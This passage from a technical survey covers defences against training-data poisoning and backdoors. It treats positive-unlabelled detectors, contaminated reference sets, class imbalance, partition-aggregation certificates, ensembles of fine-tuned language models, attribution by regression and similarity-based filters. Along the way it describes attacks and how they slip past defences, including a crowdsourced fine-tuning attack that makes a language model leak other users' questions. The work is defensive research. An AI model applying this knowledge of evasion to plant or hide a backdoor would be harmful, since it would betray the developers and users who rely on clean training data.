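Elkan and Noto's rule implies that treating unlabelled samples as negative shouldn't change the ranking, so the large gap must come from how XGBoost handles limited data. The baseline used XGBoost's standard loss and default settings. A class weight might have closed part of the gap by giving hidden positives less weight. The choice of model mattered even more than the loss, as a five-layer neural network with the focal loss had an AUPRC of only 0.13 to 0.14.

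### Known poison that is not typical

Missed poison is much harder to account for if it differs from the known poison. Elkan and Noto's rule requires every poisoned sample to be equally likely to be found, but developers will usually find the most obvious ones first.

Weights can correct for differences in the chance of discovery if the developer knows those chances. Suppose 100 of the 200 poisoned samples are obvious and 100 are subtle, and the developer has found 90 obvious ones and 30 subtle ones. Weighting each known sample by one over its chance of discovery, 1/0.9 or 1/0.3, makes each group count as 100 samples. *PUe* (2026) builds such weights into the positive-unlabelled loss. The developer still has to estimate the chances, and the 30 known subtle samples have to represent all 100.

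Weighting does not help with poison that had no chance of being discovered. Suppose the 120 known poisoned samples are all the poison from three accounts, while the 80 missed ones come from two accounts that used another trigger. All 80 examples of the second trigger are then labelled clean. A detector trained on these labels could find every known poisoned sample in a held-out test and none of the other 80, so its measured recall would be 100% when its true recall was 60%.

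### Contaminated reference sets

Many defences against poisoning compare the data, or the trained main model, with a small reference set that the developer believes to be clean. They don't learn from known poison. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put a few poisoned samples into the reference sets of five such defences.

| Defence and its purpose | Measure | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set | Poisoned samples in the contaminated set |
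|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: find poisoned images | Poison caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD: find poisoned models | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 of 1,000 |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 of 100 |

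A single poisoned image was enough to disable the frequency detector. MW-Net was less fragile. It lost about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its reference set was mislabelled, but still did better than the 70% reached without any defence.

Inspection can't guarantee a clean reference set. People were good at spotting images with wrong labels, but according to a summary in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators missed over 86% of attacks that slightly alter an image and leave its label correct. Several automated methods picked clean samples less reliably than random selection. Zeng and colleagues propose searching for the split of the data at which a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other, because poison follows a different distribution from clean data. They report that this method picked completely clean reference sets under a wide range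 of attacks.

Random selection is a better option when poison is as rare as in the running example. If 80 poisoned samples remain hidden, 100 random samples have less than a 1% chance of including one, and 1,000 have about an 8% chance. If the 80 come from two accounts, taking all 100 samples from each of ten random accounts lowers the chance of including any poison to 0.2%, though a set that did include poison would contain at least 40 poisoned samples. This trade-off is good for a defence that fails after one poisoned sample.

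### Unequal classes in the main model's task

The main model's classes can also be unequal, and *RPP* studies how this affects backdoors. It removes images from most classes of standard datasets so that the largest class is up to 200 times the size of the smallest. The attacker takes images from small classes, adds a trigger and labels them as the largest class. The main model is already biased towards predicting that class, so the attacker needs less poison to cause that prediction.

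With a fixed number of poisoned images, the attack succeeded more often as the classes became more unequal. Removing clean images to create the imbalance also raises the poisoned share, which could explain this result, but the effect remained when the share was held at 0.3%. With deliberately weak triggers, the success rate of one attack, WaNet, rose from 36% with equal classes to 55% at a class ratio of 200.

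Defences also weakened. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that six defences detected when the trigger was a simple patch.

| Defence | Equal classes | Class ratio 10 | Class ratio 100 | Class ratio 200 | False-positive rate at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 35.2% | 29.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| STRIP | 98.5% | 63.4% | 49.5% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
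| TED | 100% | 90.4% | 76.9% | 46.7% | 12.6% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.4% | 91.2% | 85.4% | 51.7% | 17.8% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 96.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 14.3% |

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual groups or directions in the data, and large classes dominate such patterns. The test in *RPP* scores each image separately. The developer first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor, then adds random noise to each image three times and computes

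score = average over the noisy copies of the largest change in any class probability

A trigger tends to keep the prediction from changing, so poisoned images usually have low scores. The threshold is set using about 100 calibration images that are assumed to be clean. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, it is the sixth-lowest of their scores. Unlike in the frequency detector, one poisoned image among them would barely change the threshold, but six could lower it enough that the detector misses much of the poison.

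Both of the method's guarantees need qualification. The first is that the false-positive rate should average at most 6% with 100 calibration images, but measured rates reached 31%. The bound assumes that calibration images and inspected clean images are interchangeable, but the preliminary model has trained on the inspected images and not on the calibration images, and the two sets may have different class proportions. When the calibration images had the same class imbalance as the training data, the rates were between 0.5% and 13.7% for the simple patch but reached 23% for other triggers.

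Even a 6% rate would be far too high for the running example, because precision would be about 0.3%. With 100 calibration images, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is about 1%. Guaranteeing 0.01% would require about 10,000 clean images.

The second guarantee is that the test will catch a poisoned image if the size of its trigger is at least

R = σ · [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Here σ is the noise strength, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and ζ is the detection threshold. The model assigns the triggered image to the attacker's class with probability p, and q is an upper limit on the probability that it assigns a noisy copy without the trigger to that class. Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.99 and q = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, which is typical when the classes are equal in size, R is about 1.3. At a class ratio of 200, the threshold falls to about 0.001 and R rises to about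 3.6.

However, the published proof shows only that a score below the threshold implies a trigger at least as large as R. This means the test can't catch smaller triggers, but it doesn't guarantee that the test catches all larger ones. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and the results are good but uneven. At a class ratio of 200, the method caught only about 42% of the poison from two attacks designed to evade detection.

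Rebalancing the classes can improve some defences that compare samples with their neighbours. One such defence flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours, which puts small classes at a disadvantage. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports near-perfect results at every class ratio after copying images until all classes were equally large. However, k must be much larger than the number of copies of each image, or a poisoned image's own copies will outvote its other neighbours.

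### Rebalancing the main model

A developer may also rebalance the main model's training so that it learns its rare classes. How this affects an attack depends on which class contains the poison. Suppose 10,000 of the million customer messages are labelled "complaint", including all 200 poisoned ones. If class weights make both classes count equally, the poison's share of the total weight rises from 0.02% to 1%. If the 200 are in the common class instead, their share falls to 0.01%.

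Rebalancing only slightly weakened the attacks in *RPP*, although they mostly put the poison in the largest class, where rebalancing should reduce its effect. At a class ratio of 200, adjusting the model's outputs for class frequency lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 94.3%.

Rebalancing interferes more with *gradient matching*. In this attack, the attacker makes small changes to training images so that the updates they cause during training resemble an update that would make the model misclassify a chosen image. Mishra, He and Wang (2023), in *Towards Effective Data Poisoning for Imbalanced Classification*, found that class weights and resampling disrupt the match because they change the updates the attacker calculated in advance. This protection depends on the attacker not anticipating rebalancing. When they adapted the attack to account for it, its success improved by up to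 51% against class weights and 32% against resampling.

### Malware and intrusion detectors as targets

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues study a case where the main model is itself a security detector, a classifier that separates botnet traffic from harmless traffic. The attacker adds a trigger to some harmless training records, and the trained classifier lets through malicious traffic that carries the trigger. Checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack because the altered records are still correctly labeled "harmless". A clean reference set is expensive because experts have to examine the records.

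Existing defences did badly. With 714 poisoned records, 0.5% of the data, removing the 1,000 records that spectral signatures ranked as most suspicious caught an average of 4.8 poisoned ones, about as many as removing 1,000 at random would have caught. Activation clustering found none. A third defence removes the model's ability to do its task and then retrains it on clean data. It had no useful effect with a clean set 1% the size of the training data, and with 5% it cut the attack's success rate only from 65% to 30%.

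Severi and colleagues propose a defence that needs no verified clean data:

1. Reduce about 1,100 features to the four that matter most to a decision tree, since an attacker is likely to put the trigger there.
2. Group the harmless records into clusters, and assume that the largest is clean.
3. Train a model on that cluster and the malicious records, add the clusters on which it has the lowest loss, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in.
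4. Discard the remaining clusters, or overwrite their most important features with values from the accepted records.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, discarding the remaining clusters cut the attack's success rate against a gradient boosting model from 51% to zero. The model had an F1 score of 86% and wrongly flagged 0.21% of harmless traffic. Overwriting features instead also cut the attack's success rate to zero in that test and did less harm to the model, which had an F1 score of 91% and a false-positive rate of 0.08%. When more of the data was poisoned, up to 11% of attacks succeeded despite the overwriting.

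This difference matters because discarded clusters can contain rare but legitimate traffic, and a classifier that never trains on such traffic may raise a false alarm whenever it appears. The defence also caught less of the poison when the trigger was stealthier, leaving 31% to 65% of it in the accepted data. An attacker who knows the method could also try to place some poison in the largest cluster, which the defence accepts without testing.

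## Comparing models trained on different parts of the suspect data

The ensembles described earlier combine several detectors trained on known poison. A developer can also train several copies of the main model on different parts of the suspect data and compare their behavior, which requires no known poisoned samples. The rarity of poison helps the developer here, because many of the parts may contain none.

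### Splitting by sample or by account

Suppose the developer in the running example divides the million samples into 50 parts of about 20,000 and trains one copy of the main model on each. If samples are assigned to parts at random, the chance that a given part receives none of the 200 poisoned ones is (49/50)^200, or 1.8%. About 49 of the 50 parts therefore contain poison, with an average of four poisoned samples each. If instead all 100 samples from each account go to the same part, the five compromised accounts can reach at most five parts, so at least 45 copies train only on clean data.

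Keeping accounts together also concentrates the poison. A part with one compromised account has 40 poisoned samples among 20,000, or 0.2% instead of 0.02%, so the model trained on it is more likely to learn what the attacker intended. This matters little as long as the 45 clean models can outvote the poisoned ones. Keeping accounts together no longer helps if the attacker spreads the 200 samples over 200 accounts, and neither does counting flags by account.

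### Majority voting and its certificate

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a guarantee. The method assigns each sample to one of k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the sample's content into a number. The rule must depend only on the sample itself, or one poisoned sample could change which parts other samples are assigned to. The method trains a separate model on each part, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes.

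Adding or removing one sample changes one part, and so at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winning class to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore cannot change unless the attacker adds or removes more samples than

certificate = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because its new content may send it to another part. The guarantee works in both directions: if the vote on the suspect data has a large enough margin, an ensemble trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer can still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

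The certificate can never exceed k/2, so with 50 parts it is at most 25, far below 200 poisoned samples. But if the developer hashes the account's identifier instead of the sample's content, each account can change only one vote, whatever it submits, and the certificate is measured in accounts. Five compromised accounts then can't overturn a vote of 31 to 19, because the closest they can make it is 26 to 24, but they could turn a vote of 30 to 20 into a tie.

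This design may leave little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting over separate parts comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models need as little data as possible to learn. Smaller gains are still possible. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by reusing each sample in several overlapping training sets.

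### Attacks larger than the certificate

Voting can also weaken attacks that are too large for the certificate to cover. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes, about the size of the running example's dataset. They put a black square on some training images, relabeled those images as one target class and split the data at random. The table shows how often the square then made the ensemble predict the target class.

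| Size of the square | Poisoned images | Average per part, 16 parts | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 2 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 64 | 4 | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 8 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 24 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 80 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 240 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

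Splitting the data leaves each part with about the same share of poisoned samples but only a sixteenth as many of them. Attacks often weaken when the dataset and the poison shrink in proportion, an effect Wang and Feizi call *poisoning overfitting*. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share.

In the running example, a random split into 50 parts leaves about four poisoned samples in each. In this experiment, four per part were enough for the large square to succeed more than half the time. Random splitting therefore works best against faint triggers, which need many samples. A conspicuous trigger is more likely to succeed despite the split, but a detector or reviewer is also more likely to notice it.

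### The price in accuracy and computing time

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, which greatly reduces accuracy on difficult tasks. With 50 parts, Levine and Feizi's ensemble classified 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For half of the test images, its answer was correct and certified against nine additions or removals. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the median certificate fell to five, because the weaker models agreed less often. Handwritten digits are so much easier that 1,200 parts still gave 96% accuracy and a median certificate of 448.

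On the 1,000-class images, Wang and Feizi saw accuracy fall from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts and 18.3% with sixteen. A single model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, so voting improved accuracy only to a limited extent. As a quick test before splitting the data into k parts, they suggest training one model on 1/k of it and checking whether its accuracy is acceptable.

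As with the ensembles of detectors, most of the extra computation comes from using the models rather than training them, because 50 models, each trained on one of 50 parts, process no more training samples than one model trained on all the data. Wang and Feizi reduce the computation needed for classification by making each model narrower. In most layers, computation grows with the square of the width, so if the width is divided by √k, running k models takes about as much computation as running the original. In practice the saving was smaller because some layers do not shrink this way. Sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model, but they took 119 seconds instead of 15 to classify 50,000 images.

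For pretraining a language model, training a separate model on each of 50 parts of the data would probably sacrifice too much capability. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, uses 260 billion tokens. Each part would have 5.2 billion tokens, which at the same ratio suits a model with only 260 million parameters.

Fewer parts may be enough if the certificate is less pessimistic. The usual certificate assumes that a single poisoned sample can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change each model's vote, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. If ten models vote 8 to 2, the usual certificate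 guarantees the prediction against at most three flips. But if changing any one model's vote takes at least 50 flips, the attacker needs at least 150 to change the prediction.

On CIFAR-10, their method certified against a median of 219 label flips when the data was split into 10 parts, but only 173 when it was split into 1,000. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had better certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model, so splitting may not help when the model is already robust. These results mainly concern extremely wide networks, and the mathematics is exact only at infinite width. They also assume that the attacker can only flip labels, so they don't cover attacks that add new texts containing a trigger.

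### Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning makes it practical to use many parts, because each copy starts from a model that already works. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each part with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning all 500 copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The ensemble of these copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

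For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples to make the ensemble issue a different valid tool call. The running example has only 200 poisoned samples, so a developer with 500 parts and equally one-sided votes would not need to keep each account's samples in the same part. This guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If someone had poisoned the pretraining data, all 500 copies of the model would inherit the backdoor.

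Running the 500 models one after another raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Enough parallel hardware would reduce it again. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Guarantees are weaker for longer text because the models vote on one token at a time, and a single changed token can alter everything after it. In a test with the data split into 20 parts, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only the first 1.4 tokens of one model's answers, on average, against five changed training examples. Ruling out one particular harmful answer is easier, and that guarantee covered about 19 tokens.

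They also tried a real attack that poisoned 10% of the data, so all 20 parts contained poison and the certificate gave no protection. In one case, the attack succeeded in 48.9% of responses from a single model and 5.7% of those from the ensemble. Dilution and the voting itself may each explain some of this drop. If each model gives the attacker's intended response less than half the time, the majority vote usually won't produce that response, even when every model has learned the backdoor.

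### Routing samples by estimated risk

Hashing spreads samples evenly across the models, which is often the worst arrangement for poisoned ones. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) instead sends the samples that look most suspicious to the same model, so that the others can outvote it. It estimates each sample's risk from its distance to a rough boundary between the classes, the labels of its neighbours and its distance to the centre of each class.

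In principle this suits the running example. The developer could use the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and send everything it flags to one of the 50 parts. That part would receive 180 poisoned samples. The 20 that the detector misses could reach at most 20 of the other parts, so at least 29 of the 50 would be clean, which is a majority. This requires no information about accounts, and the clean samples that the detector wrongly flags stay in use. But the developer gives up the certificate, because where a sample goes now depends on a detector that the attacker may be able to influence or evade.

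The measured gains are small. Bena and colleagues flipped 2% to 11% of the labels in an email dataset to make a spam filter miss more spam. Compared with a single model, routing by risk raised recall by 0.020 on average and hashing raised it by 0.014. Most of the benefit came when at least 6% of the labels were flipped. At 5% or less, the risk-based ensembles were slightly worse on average than a single model. Even 5% is still hundreds of times the poisoned share in the running example. They also tuned the risk thresholds separately for each attack, which a developer facing an unknown attacker could not do.

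Sending the poisoned samples to one model in an ensemble can lower recall even when the developer knows exactly which samples are poisoned. On a second dataset, which describes molecules, an ensemble that sent only those samples to one model had a recall of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a single undefended model. The dataset had only about 1,500 training samples, too few to divide, and the poison was concentrated in a few regions. Deleting the known poison worked better than routing it on both datasets, so routing makes sense only when the developer is unsure which samples are poisoned.

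### From disagreement to the responsible accounts

Disagreement between the models can also help the developer find the poison. Suppose a user reports a prompt that triggers the backdoor. If each account's data is kept in one part, the five models trained on poison may give the attacker's output while the other 45 answer normally. The suspect parts contain all five compromised accounts and 995 honest ones. If the developer splits the accounts again with a different hash function and repeats the test, about a tenth of those honest accounts will land in suspect parts again. After four splits, about one honest account would have landed in a suspect part every time, along with the five compromised ones. The 200 training runs would process as much data as four runs on the whole dataset.

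This comparison only works if the developer has a prompt that triggers the backdoor. On ordinary prompts, models trained on different data disagree for many reasons unrelated to poisoning, and a part with several contributors working in a rare language may stand out more than one with poison. The 40 poisoned samples that one account supplies must also be enough to create the backdoor. If the attack needs 100, none of the 50 models will have it.

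Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, avoid that last problem by training on random subsets of many sizes. Their method also starts from a prediction that the developer already knows is wrong, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a probability p at random from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and include each source of data with that probability. A source can be a sample, an account or a website.
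2. Train a model on the subset and record y, the score it gives to the wrong answer.
3. Repeat with new subsets, then fit a linear regression that predicts y from which sources each subset included.

A source's coefficient estimates how much adding it to a random subset raises the score of the wrong answer. If each source is included with probability p, the regression codes an included source as 1/p and an excluded one as −1/(1 − p), up to a constant factor. These values average zero at every p, so a source's coefficient doesn't rise just because the source appears more often in large subsets.

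There are usually far fewer models than sources, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. Lin and colleagues use LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. This relies on only a few sources mattering. If only k of N sources matter, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k · log N instead of N.

To limit false alarms, they also give each source a *knockoff*, a dummy column drawn at random in the same way but with no effect on the training data. At their strictest setting, they select a source only if it outscores its own dummy by more than any dummy outscores its source.

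Removing one sample at a time from the full dataset is a simpler test, but it fails here because the remaining poisoned samples keep the backdoor working. A standard method for estimating the effect of such removals ranked only 2 of 20 poisoned images among the 190 most influential.

The table gives results for the regression. Each "fine-tuned" model is the finished main model trained briefly on its subset, which makes it forget the data left out.

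| Data and type of source | Sources | Poisoned sources | Models, approximate number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, images, from scratch | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, images, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, images, from scratch | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, images, fine-tuned | 49,970 | 20 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
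| ImageNet, web locations, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, users or groups of users, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Precision is high throughout, although the averages leave out cases in which the method selected nothing. The ImageNet test is close to the running example, with 100 poisoned images from 5 sources in a dataset of about 1.2 million. At the same ratio of models to k · log N, searching for 5 accounts among 10,000 in the running example would take about 800 models, while searching for 200 samples among a million would take about 48,000. Unlike Lin and colleagues, the developer would not know k in advance and would have to guess how many models to train.

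Fine-tuning took 7.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 108.5 for training from scratch, but the results are noisier. With 20 poisoned images and 2,500 models, recall was 0.8% after fine-tuning and 58.8% after training from scratch. Even fine-tuning is slow for a large main model. If one run took an hour, 800 would take 33 days on the same machine. But the developer can reuse the models to investigate every later bad prediction, because the subsets do not depend on the prediction.

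The method can also separate simultaneous attacks. When Lin and colleagues planted three different triggers in 20 images each, it identified the images that caused each bad prediction with a precision of 96% to 97%. SCAn, a detector that looks for unusual clusters, put nearly all the poisoned images into one group with many clean ones.

A two-level version reduces the number of models further. Lin and colleagues sorted 307,159 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups by the date of their first review and poisoned 15 reviewers in two of the groups. Each subset first included or excluded whole groups, then individual reviewers within the included groups. They used one regression to identify the responsible groups and another to search for poisoned reviewers within them. With 1,588 models, the two-level version found about 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, while the ordinary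 version found none. The two-level version needs fewer models only when the poison is confined to a few groups, which is plausible if an attacker opens all the accounts at about the same time but not if the attacker hijacks old ones. In the running example, the groups could be the accounts, but once the developer has identified five accounts, reading their 500 samples would be quicker than running another regression.

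## Detecting poison from few or no known examples

Copying, weighting and interpolating poisoned samples help little when a developer has confirmed only one or two, and are impossible when the developer has confirmed none. The alternatives instead require resources such as a few verified clean samples, a good encoder or a trained copy of the main model.

### What two known samples are worth

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose an encoder turns each text into 768 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and poison shifts a text by 5 standard deviations in one direction. The detector draws a line from the average clean text to the average of the n known poisoned texts, and scores every text by its position along that line. The average of n samples is off by about 1/√n in each feature, so the line points partly in a random direction. Along it, the two classes are about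 this many standard deviations apart:

separation = 25 / √(25 + 768/n)

| Known poisoned samples | Separation | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 28% |
| 200 | 4.7 | 83% |
| Direction known exactly | 5.0 | 90% |

Rebalancing does not improve the first row. Duplicating the two known samples or applying class weights does not change their average, and SMOTE can only place new samples on the line segment between them. Undersampling to complete balance reduces the separation to 0.9, because the clean average is then also computed from only two samples.

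A better representation would help far more. If an encoder preserved the same shift in only ten features, two known samples would give a separation of 4.6 and a recall of 80%.

### One-class detectors

A *one-class detector* learns what normal data look like and flags whatever doesn't fit. *Meta-Learning for One-Class Classification with Few Examples using Order-Equivariant Network* (2020) describes the usual aim as learning a boundary around normal samples, which are easier to collect in large numbers than abnormal ones. Deep SVDD, a common version, trains a neural network to place normal samples close to a central point and scores each new sample by its distance from that point. Class imbalance is no obstacle because the detector trains only on normal samples.

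The drawback is that distance measures how far a text is from the clean average, but not in which direction. In the model above, a clean text's squared distance from that average is about 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A poisoned text's squared distance is only about 25 higher, well within the normal variation. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a distance-based detector would find about 0.1% of the poison, compared with 90% for a detector that used the poison's direction. The distance-based detector would also flag texts in a rare language as readily as poison.

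One-class training usually assumes that all the unlabelled data are normal. Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023) call this assumption impractical in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, and they correct the loss for hidden anomalies, much as positive-unlabelled learning does. *RoSAS* (2023) also warns that hidden anomalies mislead detectors about samples that resemble them. If 0.02% of the data are poisoned, the hidden poison would hardly move the centre of the data. A detector that judges samples by their nearest neighbours is more vulnerable, because 40 variants of one text are close neighbours and make each other look normal.

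Known poison examples can partly guide the detector. *Deep Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes methods that add a term to the Deep SVDD loss to push known anomalies away from the centre. It reports that a few labelled anomalies can improve detection substantially, although they rarely cover every type. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that a detector should not treat anomalies as one compact class, because they need not resemble one another. This applies more to machine faults or unusual medical scans than to poison from a single attacker, whose samples must all teach the main model the same thing.

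The developer can also choose which samples to inspect. In most research on this, experts label the samples that look most abnormal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Active Anomaly Detection based on Deep One-class Classification*, argue that for Deep SVDD it is better to label uncertain samples near the boundary. They also train the model on both the normal and the abnormal samples that the experts identify. Each change improved detection across seven datasets, and the two together worked best.

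### A test on crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested anomaly detectors on poison that looks ordinary. Their attacker contributes to a dataset of questions and answers and wants the finished model to reveal other people's questions. The attacker submits a normal question and answer, then a second record that pairs a request such as "Please provide a question about" some topic with the same question. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data.

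With one 14-billion-parameter model, adding 100 of these records to 5,040 clean ones (about 2% of the total) let the attacker recover 8.4% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. Fifty records worked about as well. The attacker could see only the model's text output and did not need to know which base model the developer had used.

Furukawa and Oprea then tried to filter out the 100 records using three anomaly detectors for text. CVDD learns vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains on artificial tasks about tokens and sequences, and SIK converts text embeddings into sparse features. They applied each detector to the requests alone, the responses alone and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. They also had a language model judge whether each record was relevant, responsive and safe.

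CVDD had the best result, an F1 score of 0.378 on the responses. It flagged about 38 poisoned responses and 65 clean ones, for a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison. The language-model judge had a recall of 4.1% and a precision of 1.7%, slightly worse than picking records at random. The test favored the anomaly detectors, because the 2% cutoff matched the true share of poison.

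The filters scored each text by how unusual it was, without any example of the attack. A developer who had confirmed one poisoned record could have searched for requests with the same wording and probably found most of the others. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors, which discards evidence when an attacker repeats a request. An attacker could avoid a simple search by varying the wording, but would then have to check that the attack still worked.

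### Similarity to a few verified samples

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses both kinds of verified sample without fitting any parameters to them. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the verified set has 22 images from the suspect data: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. An encoder φ turns each image into 256 numbers. SAGE then gives image x the score

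score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · sim(x, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Both sums run over the verified images j. The label gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and sim is the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs, which ranges from −1 to 1. The score is the share of poison among the verified images, weighted by similarity. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

The scale τ controls how strongly the nearest images dominate. If x is equally similar to all 20 clean images and equally similar to both poisoned ones, its score reaches 0.5 when

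similarity to poison − similarity to clean = ln(20/2) / τ

Han and colleagues report values of τ of about 13.0 and 3.5 for what appear to be the same settings. The required difference is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so the choice matters for reproducing the method. The imbalance within the verified set acts as a threshold, since using 200 clean images instead of 20 would raise the required difference to 0.35 at τ = 13.

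The encoder and τ come from training on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes. Each training step uses four groups of 200 images, with two images from every class in each group. One group serves as the reference set, and the encoder predicts the classes of the other images using the same similarity-weighted average. The groups then swap roles. The encoder therefore learns to place similar images close together, which the score relies on, and the handful of verified samples can't cause it to overfit.

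### Results on images

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three attacks that subtly alter training images so that the main model misclassifies one chosen picture. Each attack poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images (1%), and they averaged the results over 20 poisoned datasets. Across the three strengths of alteration tested, SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of the poisoned images. Without a defence, two of the attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials and the third in 15% to 35%. With SAGE, no attack succeeded in more than 5%.

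The main model's accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The largest drops came when Han and colleagues trained it from scratch on the cleaned data, but the drops were equally large with a rival defence that removed only about 200 images. The loss of images is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drops.

Han and colleagues report inconsistent numbers of clean images removed. Their table of removals implies between 272 and 506, or 0.55% to 1.0% of the clean images, depending on the attack and its strength. For the weakest alterations, the table implies 347 to 506, but their discussion of the verified set gives only 180 to 220. They do not explain the difference. The larger numbers are safer for planning because they come with exact averages for each attack.

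SAGE was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 images in 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisoned images and removed 61 clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but that was only a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials. If the verified set again had two clean images per class, it had 400 in total, and the rule above would have set a much stricter threshold. That could explain both the missed poison and the small number of false alarms.

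Backdoors were also harder to remove. Han and colleagues tested four backdoor attacks that leave the labels correct and poison 1% of CIFAR-10. Without a defence, each succeeded on about 90% of images with the trigger. SAGE reduced the success rates to 13%, 27%, 34% and 46%. Another defence reduced all four to 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the main model's accuracy was only 46% to 55%.

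Training the encoder took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring 50,000 images took another four. At that speed, scoring a million images would take 80 minutes.

### Coverage of the clean classes

SAGE works much better when the developer verifies equal numbers of clean images from each class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random instead, SAGE needed about five verified poisoned images to find as much poison as it otherwise found with two. They report that it also removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of 180 to 220. They conclude that the distribution of clean examples across classes matters more than the number of verified examples. Their evidence is strongest for the number of poisoned examples, which is what their comparison varies.

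The likely reason is that some classes are missing. A random selection of 20 images has a 79% chance of missing at least one of ten equally common classes. Images from a missing class have no close clean reference, so a slight resemblance to the poison can be enough to flag them.

In the running example, the verified clean texts would have to cover languages and topics as well as the main model's classes. A random sample of 20 has a 98% chance of containing no texts in the rare language from the earlier example, so the developer should add some deliberately.

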